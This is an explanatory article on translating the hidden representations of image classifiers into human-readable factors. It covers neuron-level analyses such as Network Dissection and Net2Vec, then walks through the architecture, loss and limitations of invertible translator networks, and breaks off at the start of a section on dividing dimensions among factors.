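# Translating the Hidden Representations of Image Classifiers into Human-Readable Factors

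## What a classifier's hidden layers hold and why they need translating

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A convolutional neural network does this through a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into the next. The input (pixel colours) and the output (a score for each class) are easy to read, but the arrays in between, called hidden representations, are not. Training adjusts the network's weights until the final scores come out right, and nobody decides what a given number in the middle should stand for. To find out what a classifier takes from a picture, for example whether it uses an animal's outline or the colour of the background, researchers train a second model, a translator, that rewrites a hidden representation as quantities with human names.

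### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-101, a widely used classifier with 101 layers, is a good example for following a picture through a network. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) gives the network's array sizes for a colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels, and the totals come from multiplying each array's dimensions.

| Stage | Height × width × channels | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
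| Input picture | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 |
| First convolution | 64 × 64 × 64 | 262,144 |
| Max pooling | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| 3 blocks of convolutions | 32 × 32 × 256 | 262,144 |
| 4 blocks | 16 × 16 × 512 | 131,072 |
| 23 blocks | 8 × 8 × 1024 | 65,536 |
| 3 blocks | 4 × 4 × 2048 | 32,768 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 × 2048 | 2,048 |
| Final linear layer | one score per class | 1,000 |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the array. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products, so the result is high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. Each filter produces one map, or channel, so the first layer's 64 filters produce 64 channels. The network then sets negative results to zero; without this step, the whole chain would amount to one big weighted sum. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small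 window. In later layers, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows, so the network checks for more patterns at fewer positions. At the end it averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 4 × 4 grid, and the linear layer computes a separate weighted sum of those averages for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest sum.

Papers use "neuron", "unit", "filter" and "channel" almost interchangeably to mean either one of these maps or the single number obtained by averaging it.

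### Taking the numbers out

Call the classifier f and the picture x. Cutting the network after a chosen layer gives two parts: Φ, everything up to and including that layer, and Ψ, everything after it. Then

f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)), with z = Φ(x)

and z is the hidden representation. Extracting it takes no special machinery. One runs the picture through Φ, copies the layer's output and writes it as one long list of height × width × channels numbers, or else averages each channel first and keeps one number per channel. The classifier's weights stay frozen throughout. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, make a point of this, because networks that researchers redesign to be readable typically lose accuracy. A retrained network would also be a different network from the one in question.

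They cut two classifiers in this way. The first is a small network that recognises handwritten digits in random colours with about 97 percent accuracy. Its first four convolutions each halve the height and width, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. A fifth convolution has filters as large as the remaining grid, so it reduces the whole grid to 64 numbers, which a single linear layer turns into class scores. They cut just before that linear layer, so z has 64 entries and Ψ is one table of weights. The second classifier is ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101. They trained ResNet-50 to distinguish kinds of animal by their faces and cut it after the convolutional layers, where z has 2,048 entries, one per channel.

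### Why reading one neuron at a time falls short

The entries of such a vector can be hard to interpret one at a time, by looking at the pictures that make each entry large, because a network represents one concept through many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is called distributed coding. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) gives an example in which a regression predicts a volleyball concept from neuron activations. Among the neurons the regression relies on most, number 465 responds to the edge between a volleyball net and the background, to some grid-like textures that are not nets, and apparently to balls high in the air. Number 340 responds to athletes in indoor gyms, and number 297 to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in the frame. None of the three stands for volleyball, and neuron 465 does not stand for any single thing.

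The neuron-by-neuron reading had its best case in 2017. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts, whole objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit k they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the data. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture and kept the region above that level, M_k(x). Then they compared it with the region L_c(x) that carries the label of concept c:

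IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The score is the shared area divided by the combined area, with each area summed over the pictures. A unit counted as a detector if its highest score passed 0.04, and it took the label with that score. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. AlexNet, an early classifier, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. In conv5, human raters found 71 percent of the labels descriptive, compared with 91 percent for labels that people had written. In conv1, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, since Broden has few words for low-level patterns. Even a unit that clearly matches a concept scores badly if that concept is missing from Broden.

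Earlier work had found no difference between individual units and random mixtures of units, and Bau and colleagues tested this in their main experiment. They multiplied the 256 channels of conv5 in a scene-classifying AlexNet by a random rotation Q. This doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the next layer can undo the rotation by applying Qᵀ first, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. So training aligns some concepts with single neurons, and a layer's readability is separate from its accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish how much of a concept one neuron holds, because with a threshold of 0.04, a unit that covers a small fraction of the dog pixels can still count as a dog detector.

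Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured that remainder. They start from a counting argument: a layer has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts, so the network must combine channels somehow. Using Broden and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), they learned one weight per filter for each concept and predicted the concept's region from all filters together:

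M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here A_k is the map of filter k, T_k is its activation threshold, 1[…] is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Setting every weight but one to zero gives the single-filter case, so the comparison is fair. A parallel test checked only whether the concept occurs anywhere in the picture, using each filter's average activation.

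Combinations of filters outperformed the best single filter on average in every layer, by up to a factor of four even for plain colours. In conv5 they matched or beat it for 75.7 percent of concepts when marking regions and for 88.1 percent when detecting presence. The exceptions seem to reflect a shortage of data more than the existence of single-concept neurons, since 103 of the 133 concepts that failed the presence test in conv5 had at most 20 positive training pictures. Presence detection levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Performance at marking regions peaked at 16 filters for objects, 128 for colours and only 8 for parts and materials. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop after 8 filters to unstable training, so that peak is weak evidence of how many filters carry a material.

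A single filter can also respond to several concepts. Filter 66 of conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the region test, about 15 percent of conv1 filters were the best single filter for 20 or more concepts. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because conv1 has so few filters that each is the best for 10.7 concepts on average.

Sheep, horses and cows are related, but later work concentrates on neurons whose triggers seem unrelated, which it calls polysemantic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces these neurons partly to superposition, in which a network fits more concepts into a layer than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. It also describes a stricter test than Broden's, in which a neuron for blue should respond to blue, stay near zero otherwise, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue when someone changes its value.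 *PURE* (2024) gives a rough count of polysemantic neurons in a ResNet with 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer. The method represents each neuron's typical images with CLIP, a model that places images and matching texts close together in one vector space, and splits them into two clusters. Splitting made the groups markedly more uniform for a few hundred neurons. Others appeared to respond to a single concept from the start, such as neuron 1028 (human arms) and neuron 1984 (crowds). *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) divides a mixed channel into several channels that each respond to one concept.

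Some evidence still favors neurons. Sparse autoencoders are models that rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as these entries. But this evidence comes from text models, and a basis can be sparse without being readable.

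### What the choice of layer and pooling rules out

A translator cannot recover from z what Φ has discarded, so the choice of layer limits what any analysis can find. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mostly colour and texture detectors in conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors in conv5. Fong and Vedaldi's scores improved with depth for most kinds of concept but not for colours. Rombach and colleagues reconstructed images from the layers of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and found that the variety of images compatible with a single z grows roughly exponentially with depth. Finding no trace of colour in the last layer is therefore evidence about that layer only, since colour may well be present in earlier layers.

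The resolution of a layer's grid also affects how well it marks regions. GoogLeNet's last layer, with 7 × 7 positions, did worse than the 14 × 14 layer of VGG16, another classifier of the period. When Fong and Vedaldi used an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 positions, it beat VGG16, so the first comparison had mostly measured resolution. The coarse grids of deep layers also caused trouble with objects that fill less than one percent of the picture.

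Averaging changes which concepts appear similar. *Net2Vec* gives each concept a vector of filter weights, and two concepts are similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat" and "horse" when the weights are learned from position maps, but "muzzle" and "paw" when they are learned from averages, presumably because an average records only that things occur in the same picture. ResNet-50's 2,048 averages have this limitation, but the digit classifier's 64 numbers may not, since its last filters cover the whole grid and can weight each position differently.

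### What a translator adds to a heatmap

A translator T is a model that researchers train after the classifier, with the classifier frozen, to map z to interpretable quantities. The simplest kind finds one direction in activation space per concept, much as *Net2Vec* does. Fong and Vedaldi name this linearity as the main limit of their method, and Esser and colleagues replace it with a non-linear map that can also run backwards. Its output comes in groups:

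T(z) = (z̃₀, z̃₁, …, z̃_K)

Each group from z̃₁ onwards is a factor, meant to vary with only one human concept. For the digit classifier, 22 of the 64 output numbers form the digit factor and 11 form the colour factor. The other 31 form the residual factor z̃₀, which captures whatever the named factors do not, such as handwriting style. A non-linear map is flexible, but Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that with such a map the link between concept and activations is no longer easy to interpret.

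An invariance is variation in images that does not change a layer's representation z. If a red 7 and a green 7 produce the same z, the layer is invariant to colour, and a translator given only z cannot tell the two pictures apart. In real networks, invariance is a matter of degree. Rombach and colleagues learn an explicit code v for the information missing from z, so that z and v together describe the picture. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later given. Rombach and colleagues produce an extreme case by showing animal faces to FaceNet, which was trained only on human faces.

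The more familiar way to explain a classifier is with a heatmap of important pixels. One common method weights the maps of a convolutional layer by their relevance to a class, adds them up and lays the result over the picture. For a red 7 on a black background, the heatmap might light up along the strokes. But the strokes carry both shape and colour, and a heatmap cannot separate properties that share the same pixels. Lee and colleagues draw this contrast more generally, saying that heatmaps show which regions of the input matter, whereas concept-based methods describe what the intermediate layers represent. With an invertible translator, a researcher can alter the colour factor alone, convert the result back into a hidden vector, pass it through Ψ and see whether the class scores change. Heatmaps have the advantage that nobody has to choose concepts in advance. A translator's named factors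 are limited to the concepts its makers supplied, and Broden had the same limitation.

### ColorMNIST and AnimalFaces

Two datasets recur in this work. ColorMNIST adds random colours to MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Because the colours are random, they carry no information about the digit, and a classifier can discard them. The experimenter also knows the digit and colour of every picture, and can check a translator's factors against them. The dataset has two versions. Esser and colleagues describe only a random colouring of the images and use a single colour factor, while Rombach and colleagues colour the digit and the background independently and use a factor for each. Numbers from one version do not carry over directly to the other.

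AnimalFaces contains roughly aligned photographs of animals' faces, sorted by kind of animal. It is closer to ordinary photography and gives no comparable guarantee, because nobody knows beforehand whether a classifier needs colour, fur texture or the outline of the head to tell the animals apart. Esser and colleagues examine two such properties in their ResNet-50, greyscale and the roundness of contours. For roundness, they had to create the example pictures that define the concept.

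## How an invertible translator works and is trained

To find out whether a ResNet-50 relies on the roundness of contours, a researcher has to do two things with a hidden vector z: read off how round the contours are, and then change the roundness and hand the altered vector back to the rest of the network. Reading only takes a map T from z to factors. Handing back takes a map in the other direction as well. Esser and colleagues therefore build T as an invertible neural network (INN), a network whose output determines its input exactly. An edit to the factors z̃ = T(z) then becomes an edit to z:

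z* = T⁻¹( T(z)* )

The star marks the edited version. Ψ can compute class scores from z* as from any other vector in that layer.

Two ordinary networks, one for each direction, could replace T and its inverse, but they would recover the original vector only approximately. If the class scores changed after an edit, the cause could be the edit or the reconstruction error, and there would be no clean way to separate them. With an exact inverse, an unedited vector comes back unchanged apart from rounding, so Ψ(T⁻¹(T(z))) = Ψ(z) and any change in the scores comes from the edit. Whether the edit changed only roundness depends on how T was trained.

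### One block, forwards and backwards

Most neural network layers have no inverse. For example, setting negative numbers to zero turns both −1 and −5 into 0, so the original number can't be recovered. An INN uses only operations that have a simple inverse formula and gets its flexibility from stacking many of them. Each block of T consists of an actnorm layer, a coupling layer and a shuffle.

Training also requires the Jacobian determinant of each operation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the operation stretches or shrinks a small volume around a point. An unrestricted network on 2,048 numbers would require computing the determinant of a 2,048 × 2,048 table for every picture. The three operations are chosen so that this calculation reduces to a sum.

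Actnorm shifts and rescales each entry with its own learned constants:

- forward: yᵢ = cᵢ (hᵢ + dᵢ)
- inverse: hᵢ = yᵢ / cᵢ − dᵢ
- log-determinant: Σ log |cᵢ|

The constants start at values that give every entry a mean of zero and a variance of one over the first training batch, and training then adjusts them.

The coupling layer does most of the work. It splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and uses each half to decide how to rescale and shift the other:

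- forward: y₁ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + m₁(h₂), then y₂ = h₂ · s₂(y₁) + m₂(y₁)
- inverse: h₂ = (y₂ − m₂(y₁)) / s₂(y₁), then h₁ = (y₁ − m₁(h₂)) / s₁(h₂)
- log-determinant: Σ log |s₁(h₂)| + Σ log |s₂(y₁)|

The products are taken entry by entry. Small fully connected networks compute the scales s₁, s₂ and the shifts m₁, m₂. On the way back, y₁ is already known, so running s₂ and m₂ forwards on it recovers h₂, and running s₁ and m₁ forwards on h₂ then recovers h₁. The networks themselves never have to be inverted, so they can be arbitrarily complicated.

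The inverse divides by the scales, so they must never be zero. In the code that Esser and colleagues released, each scale is the exponential of a number between −1 and 1, so it lies between about 0.37 and 2.72. A single coupling step can therefore shrink or stretch an entry only moderately, and strong distortions have to build up over several blocks.

The shuffle reorders the entries with a random permutation chosen before training and then kept fixed. Its inverse is the reverse permutation, and its log-determinant is zero because reordering doesn't change volumes. The coupling layer always splits the entries at the same place, so the shuffle allows entries in the same half to land in different halves later. The flow-based image generator Glow uses a learned version of this step, an invertible 1 × 1 convolution. *GLOW* (2021), a worked implementation of that model, describes this convolution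 as a generalisation of the permutation. Glow's coupling layer is simpler, since it changes one half per step and leaves the other unchanged.

The translator applies its blocks one after another, so its log-determinant is the sum of the blocks' log-determinants. It then splits the last block's output vector into the factors z̃₀ to z̃_K.

### Two numbers through a coupling step

Take h = (1.0, 2.0), so that each half is a single number. Suppose that for this input the small networks produce the scales 0.5 and 1.5 and the shifts 0.1 and 0.2. The forward pass gives

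y₁ = 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

y₂ = 2.0 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 3.2

and the log-determinant is log 0.5 + log 1.5 = −0.693 + 0.405 = −0.288 (natural logarithms). That is the logarithm of 0.75, so a tiny square around (1.0, 2.0) shrinks to three quarters of its area.

The formula leaves out how the scales and shifts change with the input, even though s₁ depends on h₂, because those derivatives don't affect the determinant. They appear on only one side of the Jacobian's diagonal. The first half-step changes h₁ and copies h₂, so its Jacobian has 0.5 and 1 on the diagonal, some number in one of the other corners and zero in the last. The determinant is 0.5 × 1 minus that number times zero, which is 0.5. The second half-step's determinant is 1.5 for the same reason.

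Inverting the step starts from (0.6, 3.2). Running s₂ and m₂ on 0.6 gives 1.5 and 0.2 again, so h₂ = (3.2 − 0.2) / 1.5 = 2.0. Running s₁ and m₁ on 2.0 gives 0.5 and 0.1, so h₁ = (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.0.

### From a probability density to a training loss

An untrained T is already invertible, and its outputs mean nothing. Training works by maximum likelihood: one assumes a simple distribution for the factors and adjusts T until the classifier's actual vectors are as probable as possible under that assumption. The link between the two spaces is the change-of-variables formula,

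p(z) = p(T(z)) · |det T′(z)|

where T′ is the Jacobian of T. The determinant corrects for stretching. If T spreads a small region of z over a region of z̃ twice as large, the same probability is spread more thinly there, and the factor of 2 makes up for it.

The assumed distribution is a standard normal for every entry of z̃, with all entries independent. The negative logarithm of that density is half the squared length plus a constant, so for one picture

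−log p(z) = ½ ‖T(z)‖² − log |det T′(z)| + constant

Shrinking every output of T towards zero would make the first term arbitrarily small, but it would also shrink the determinant and so increase the second term. If z were a single number with mean zero and variance V, and T only multiplied it by c, the average loss would be ½c²V − log c. This is smallest at c = 1/√V, where the output has a variance of one.

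Nothing in this loss refers to colour or shape. Concepts enter through pairs of pictures (xᵃ, xᵇ) that share one of them, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. If the pair shares concept F, the model assumes that factor F of the second picture follows that of the first:

z̃ᵇ_F = 0.9 z̃ᵃ_F + noise with variance 0.19

The variance is 1 − 0.9², chosen so that the second picture's factor, looked at alone, still has a variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. In all other factors, the second picture is an independent draw from the standard normal. The probability of the pair is the probability of the first picture times that of the second given the first, and taking negative logarithms gives the loss for one pair:

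ℓ = ½ Σ_k ‖z̃ᵃ_k‖² − log |det T′(zᵃ)|

  + ½ Σ_{k≠F} ‖z̃ᵇ_k‖² − log |det T′(zᵇ)|

  + ½ ‖z̃ᵇ_F − 0.9 z̃ᵃ_F‖² / 0.19

The full loss sums this over all concepts. For pairs that differ in one concept and agree in everything else, the correlation applies to every factor except the one for that concept. Training changes only the weights of T, which takes as input only the vectors that the classifier computes from pictures.

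Esser and colleagues chose a correlation of 0.9 rather than 1 to allow for badly matched pairs in the training data. At 1, the noise variance would be zero and the last term would be undefined. Their released configuration files use 0.975 instead of the paper's 0.9.

### A matching pair and a clashing pair

Suppose the shared factor has a single entry, with a = 1.0 for the first picture. For a matching second picture with b = 0.8, the shared-factor term (without the ½) is

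(0.8 − 0.9)² / 0.19 = 0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

For a clashing picture with b = −1.0 it is

(−1.0 − 0.9)² / 0.19 = 3.61 / 0.19 = 19

If the factor were not shared, b would contribute only b², which is 0.64 in the first case and 1 in the second. Declaring a factor shared therefore lowers the penalty for agreement and greatly raises the penalty for disagreement. With the value of 0.975 used in the released files, the penalty for the clashing pair rises to 79. The penalty for the matching pair also rises, to 0.62, because 0.8 is now some distance from the expected 0.975.

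If both values have variance one, the term averages 1 when their correlation is 0.9 and (1 + 0.81) / 0.19, or about 9.5, when they are unrelated. Suppose an entry of the colour factor carried information about the digit. In pairs that share a colour but show different digits, this entry would be unrelated between the two pictures, so its term would average about 9.5 instead of 1. Training on colour pairs therefore drives digit information out of the colour factor.

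The residual factor z̃₀ has no such protection. It is never treated as the shared concept, and its loss terms, ½‖z̃ᵃ₀‖² and ½‖z̃ᵇ₀‖², do not compare the two pictures. If some digit information stays there, moving it into the digit factor could lower the loss, but no term penalizes it directly. A digit factor that agrees well across pairs therefore does not prove that the residual factor is free of digit information.

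### The missing factor of one half

The pair loss printed in the CVPR paper by Esser and colleagues omits three factors of ½ that its derivation from Gaussian densities requires. The factors appear in the supplement to the later ECCV paper by Rombach and colleagues and in the released code for the first paper, so the error is fairly likely to be in the printed formula and not in the experiments.

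Implementing the loss as printed would give a translator with the wrong scale but little else wrong. If T = U/√2, the ‖T‖² in the printed loss equals ½‖U‖², and the log-determinants of T and U differ only by a constant. Minimising the printed loss over T is therefore the same as minimising the correct loss over U, so the best T is the correct translator with every output divided by √2. Each entry has a variance of ½ instead of 1, but the correlation of 0.9 within a pair and the division of information among factors stay the same.

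The scale matters when someone draws factors from a standard normal and decodes them, because the draws are then about 40 percent too wide. The paper's formula for training without pairs has a more serious misprint, a minus sign in front of the squared length, which would make the loss fall without limit as the outputs grew. The released code has the right sign.

gyoza, a later TensorFlow library that reimplements the pair loss, also includes the ½. It adds the logarithm of the noise variance, which Rombach and colleagues fold into the constant. In gyoza, the correlation can differ from pair to pair and from factor to factor, so the extra term changes the reported loss. It doesn't change what the translator learns, since the correlations come with the training data and are not adjusted.

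### Sizes and cost

Esser and colleagues used three sizes of translator. In all three, every small network has a first hidden layer followed by two more of equal width. The parameter counts below follow from these sizes and the layer definitions in the released code.

| Entries in z | Blocks | Width of the small networks | Parameters (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 512 | 27 million |
| 256 | 12 | 512 | 32 million |
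| 2,048 | 6 | 2,048 | 302 million |

The first row includes the digit classifier, and the last row is the ResNet-50. The number of blocks halves at 2,048 entries, but the small networks are four times as wide, so the translator still grows more than tenfold. Even the smallest translator is much larger than its classifier. The digit classifier has about 2.9 million weights by the same kind of count, roughly a ninth as many as its translator. A translator of this size is no easier to read than the classifier, but its output can be read.

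A translator for an earlier layer would need far more parameters. ResNet-101's 8 × 8 stage, for instance, outputs 65,536 numbers, so a translator with six blocks and small networks of width 2,048 would need about 3.4 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the networks' input and output layers. Convolutional coupling layers would need fewer because they reuse the same weights at every position, but the published translators take z as one flat vector. Rombach and colleagues avoid the problem by applying a 12-block translator to a 128-number autoencoder code instead of the layer itself.

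An invertible translator has as many outputs as inputs, whatever its width. It cannot drop the parts of z that nobody cares about, so it needs a residual factor to hold them. It also cannot add entries, so if a layer holds its concepts in superposition, the translator has too few outputs to give each concept its own entry.

Maximum likelihood training can also fail if some direction in z never varies. Suppose a channel is zero for every picture. T can multiply it by ever larger numbers, which raises the determinant and lowers the loss, while the output stays at zero. Rombach and colleagues mention this kind of degenerate solution for autoencoder codes and prevent it by having the encoder add a little noise, so that every code has some probability. The released code for the first paper adds no noise to a classifier's representations. ResNet-50 sets negative numbers to zero before averaging,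 so some of its channels could be constant or nearly constant.

### Straight lines in factor space

The effect of the inverse is easier to see with an autoencoder than with a classifier, because an autoencoder has a decoder that turns an edited vector back into a picture. Esser and colleagues computed the codes of two photographs and moved from one code to the other in equal steps along a straight line. The pictures decoded along the way showed ghosting, with traces of both originals overlapping. When they instead drew the line between the translated vectors T(z) and mapped each point back with T⁻¹ before decoding, every step gave a plausible picture.

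The codes of real photographs may occupy a bent region of the space, so a straight line between two of them can leave that region and pass through points that the decoder was not trained on. T is trained to make the same codes look like draws from a standard normal, whose high-density regions are solid balls. A straight line between two points in such a ball stays inside it. T⁻¹ then maps this line in z̃ to a curve in z that follows the region where the real codes lie.

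This argument is weaker in high dimensions. Draws from a standard normal in 64 dimensions have a length of about 8, and hardly any are much shorter. The midpoint between two independent draws has a length of about 5.7. Although its density is higher than at either end, it is still an unusual point, so T⁻¹ had few training examples near it. In the experiment, pictures decoded from such midpoints still look right, but the normal distribution doesn't guarantee this.

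A numerical test supports what the pictures show. Esser and colleagues drew random vectors from the standard normal distribution, mapped them back through T⁻¹ and decoded them into images. They measured how closely these images resembled real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features and is lower for a better match. They averaged the FID over three trials of 10,000 images each.

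| Dataset | Autoencoder with T | TwoStageVAE | WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.4 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.0 | 29.3 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 45.7 | 72.9 | 55.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.2 | 44.4 | 41.3 |

TwoStageVAE uses two autoencoders in sequence, and WGAN is a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The figures for both models come from earlier work with different networks, so the translator is not the only source of the gap. The fairer comparison leaves out T and uses the same decoder on codes drawn directly from the autoencoder's assumed distribution. Esser and colleagues show only sample images for this comparison, and these are visibly less coherent than those made with T⁻¹. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the figures are useful here as a check on T⁻¹, not as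 a standard for image generation.

Straight lines also make it possible to define a concept after training. Its direction is the average translated vector of pictures with an attribute minus the average for pictures without it. Esser and colleagues did this for beards on CelebA, using a translator trained without pairs. Moving along the beard direction added a beard, but in three of the four faces they show, it also changed the person's apparent gender, because the two attributes are correlated in the data.

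### A lossless map need not be a meaningful one

The translator that produced the beard direction loses no information, and its outputs are close to independent, but neither property made the direction correspond to one concept. Losing no information is a weak requirement. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet's conv5 was perfectly invertible, yet far fewer concepts had a detector afterward.

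When T is trained without pairs, the loss does not determine what the outputs mean. Rotating the output of any trained T by a matrix Q changes neither the length of a vector nor any volume, so the loss stays the same, although each entry of the output is now a mixture of the old ones. A version with separate entries for beard and gender, if there is one, therefore has the same loss as versions that mix them. The two papers from 2020 disagree about what such training can achieve. Esser and colleagues present it as a way to get independent concepts whose meaning a user can identify afterwards. Rombach and colleagues write that meaningful factors cannot reliably be discovered without supervision. The rotation argument supports the second paper. A user may well find an interpretable direction in such a space, as with the beards, but not because the training favored it.

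Pairs remove most of this freedom. A rotation that mixed the colour and digit factors would make the colour entries match less closely in colour pairs, which would raise the shared-factor term. Rotations within a single factor remain unconstrained because they don't change the distance between z̃ᵇ_F and 0.9 z̃ᵃ_F. The 11 entries of the digit classifier's colour factor therefore have meaning only as a group, so the third entry, for example, has no fixed meaning of its own.

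The assumption of independent factors can also conflict with the data. On CelebA, Esser and colleagues plotted one factor for gender against one for beards and found an empty corner where women with beards would be. Training encourages the factors to vary independently, but gender and beards are correlated in these photographs, and an invertible map cannot supply the missing examples. Someone who sets the two factors separately can choose a combination that neither the translator nor the classifier was trained on.

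### Frozen features and classifiers built to be invertible

The same construction has been useful beyond the original experiments because it requires little of the underlying network. Rombach and colleagues trained a semantic translator on the codes of a frozen autoencoder for CelebA, with factors such as glasses and hair colour. They also extended the coupling layer so that its small networks receive the classifier's representation as an extra input, which makes it possible to study what the classifier has discarded. gyoza implements the pair loss for any vectors a user supplies.

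The alternative is to make the classifier itself invertible, all the way from the pixels. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, do this with a model called ProtoFlow. An invertible network g turns the picture into a vector of latent numbers, and each class has several normal distributions in that space, which serve as its prototypes. The class probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, with all classes equally likely beforehand:

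p(y | x) = p(g(x) | y) / Σ_c p(g(x) | c)

The Jacobian determinant of g is the same for every class, so it cancels. Drawing points from a prototype's distribution and running g backwards produces images that show what the prototype represents. This requires no separate decoder, whose errors could distort the result. It also requires no later translation step, because the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision.

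ProtoFlow has the limitation that Esser and colleagues wanted to avoid, because it explains only itself and can't be attached to a ResNet-50 that is already in use. The requirement that input and output be the same size now applies to the whole picture, which means 12,288 numbers for a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels. That is also the largest picture ProtoFlow accepts, although Carmichael and colleagues attribute this limit to the pretrained flow models available to them. Its accuracy is 99.4 percent on MNIST, 91.5 on CIFAR-10 and 69.8 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier flow-based classifier in their comparison reached 91.3 percent and the best other prototype network 85.3. On the harder Flowers-102 and Oxford-IIIT Pet datasets, ProtoFlow reached 59.8 and 53.6 percent, and Carmichael and colleagues report that they could not eliminate overfitting there. They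 do not compare it with an ordinary ResNet, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by making the classifier invertible.

ProtoFlow also shows that a model can be exactly invertible and still have unreadable parts. Carmichael and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with and without an extra loss term that encourages the same prediction for two altered versions of a picture. With the term, the centre of each prototype decoded to a recognisable image, but random draws from the same prototype decoded to noise. Without it, the centres were blurred, but the draws looked like real members of the class. Someone who looked only at the centres would have wrongly judged the model trained with the term more interpretable. Many prototypes were also redundant, since removing about 90 percent of them on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

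## How factors are given a human meaning

In the 2020 method, a factor gets its human meaning from image pairs, so whoever assembles the pairs defines the concept. An exact inverse guarantees that an edit to a factor becomes a clean edit to z, but not that the factor labelled "colour" has anything to do with colour. Esser and colleagues made pairs from existing labels and from two sketches by a user. They also trained translators without any pairs and left it to a person to name the result.

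### Pairs drawn from labels

The code that Esser and colleagues released builds the ColorMNIST pairs during training. For each picture, it picks one of two concepts, digit or colour, at random. If it picks digit, it adds a second picture of the same digit and gives each picture its own random colour. If it picks colour, it adds a picture drawn from the whole dataset and gives both the same colour. About one colour pair in ten therefore shows the same digit twice. This does no harm because the two digits are drawn independently, as the loss assumes.

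The translator receives only the information that a pair shares a digit or a colour, not which digit or colour it is. This makes it possible to define concepts that are hard to label. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that collecting photographs of different people in the same glasses is easier than inventing labels for styles of glasses.

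For the CelebA faces, the released code uses four yes/no labels for eyeglasses, male, no beard and smiling. A glasses pair can be two faces with glasses or two without, and Rombach and colleagues define smiling in the same way. When both faces have glasses, the frames usually differ in shape, so training pushes frame shape out of the glasses factor and probably into the residual. The second picture is otherwise random, but traits that correlate with the shared label still tend to match. For example, if a pair is matched on the beard label and the first face has a beard, the second will almost always be a man's face too.

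### Two sketches instead of labels

Datasets rarely have labels for properties such as the roundness of contours, so Esser and colleagues ask the user for two sketches, one made mostly of round curves and one mostly of angular lines. A style-transfer network then redraws every training picture x twice, as xᵃ in the style of the first sketch and as xᵇ in the style of the second. They trained this network on AnimalFaces for content and on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, for style.

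(x, xᵃ), (x, xᵇ) and (xᵃ, xᵇ) serve as pairs that differ only in roundness, so the agreement term of the pair loss applies to every other factor, including the residual.

Such a factor captures everything the style transfer changes. The two sketches differ in roundness, but both also differ from a photograph in texture and line, and two of the three combinations pair an original photograph with a redrawn one. The loss allows only the roundness factor to vary within a pair, so that factor also captures differences in texture. The style transfer includes a second network that penalises unrealistic results, which probably reduces but does not eliminate the problem. Esser and colleagues found that their animal classifier responds to this factor and concluded that the classifier relies to some degree on the shape of contours. Texture could plausibly explain the response instead, since Rombach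 and colleagues later found that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs cannot recognise stylised pictures.

### What ends up in the residual factor

The residual factor can contain properties that are easy to name. Esser and colleagues trained a translator on an autoencoder for AnimalFaces with only one named factor, the kind of animal. They combined that factor from one photograph with the residual from another and decoded the result. The decoded pictures showed the first photograph's kind of animal looking in the same direction as the animal in the second. In the same experiment on DeepFashion, which contains photographs of people in varied poses, the clothing came from the photograph that supplied the named factor and the pose came from the one that supplied the residual. Gaze and pose were in the residual only because no pairs defined them as factors.

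Checking what a factor means is simple with an autoencoder because it has a decoder. A classifier has no decoder, so the training pairs are the only basis for naming its factors unless someone tests the factors against labels.

### Dividing the dimensions among the factors

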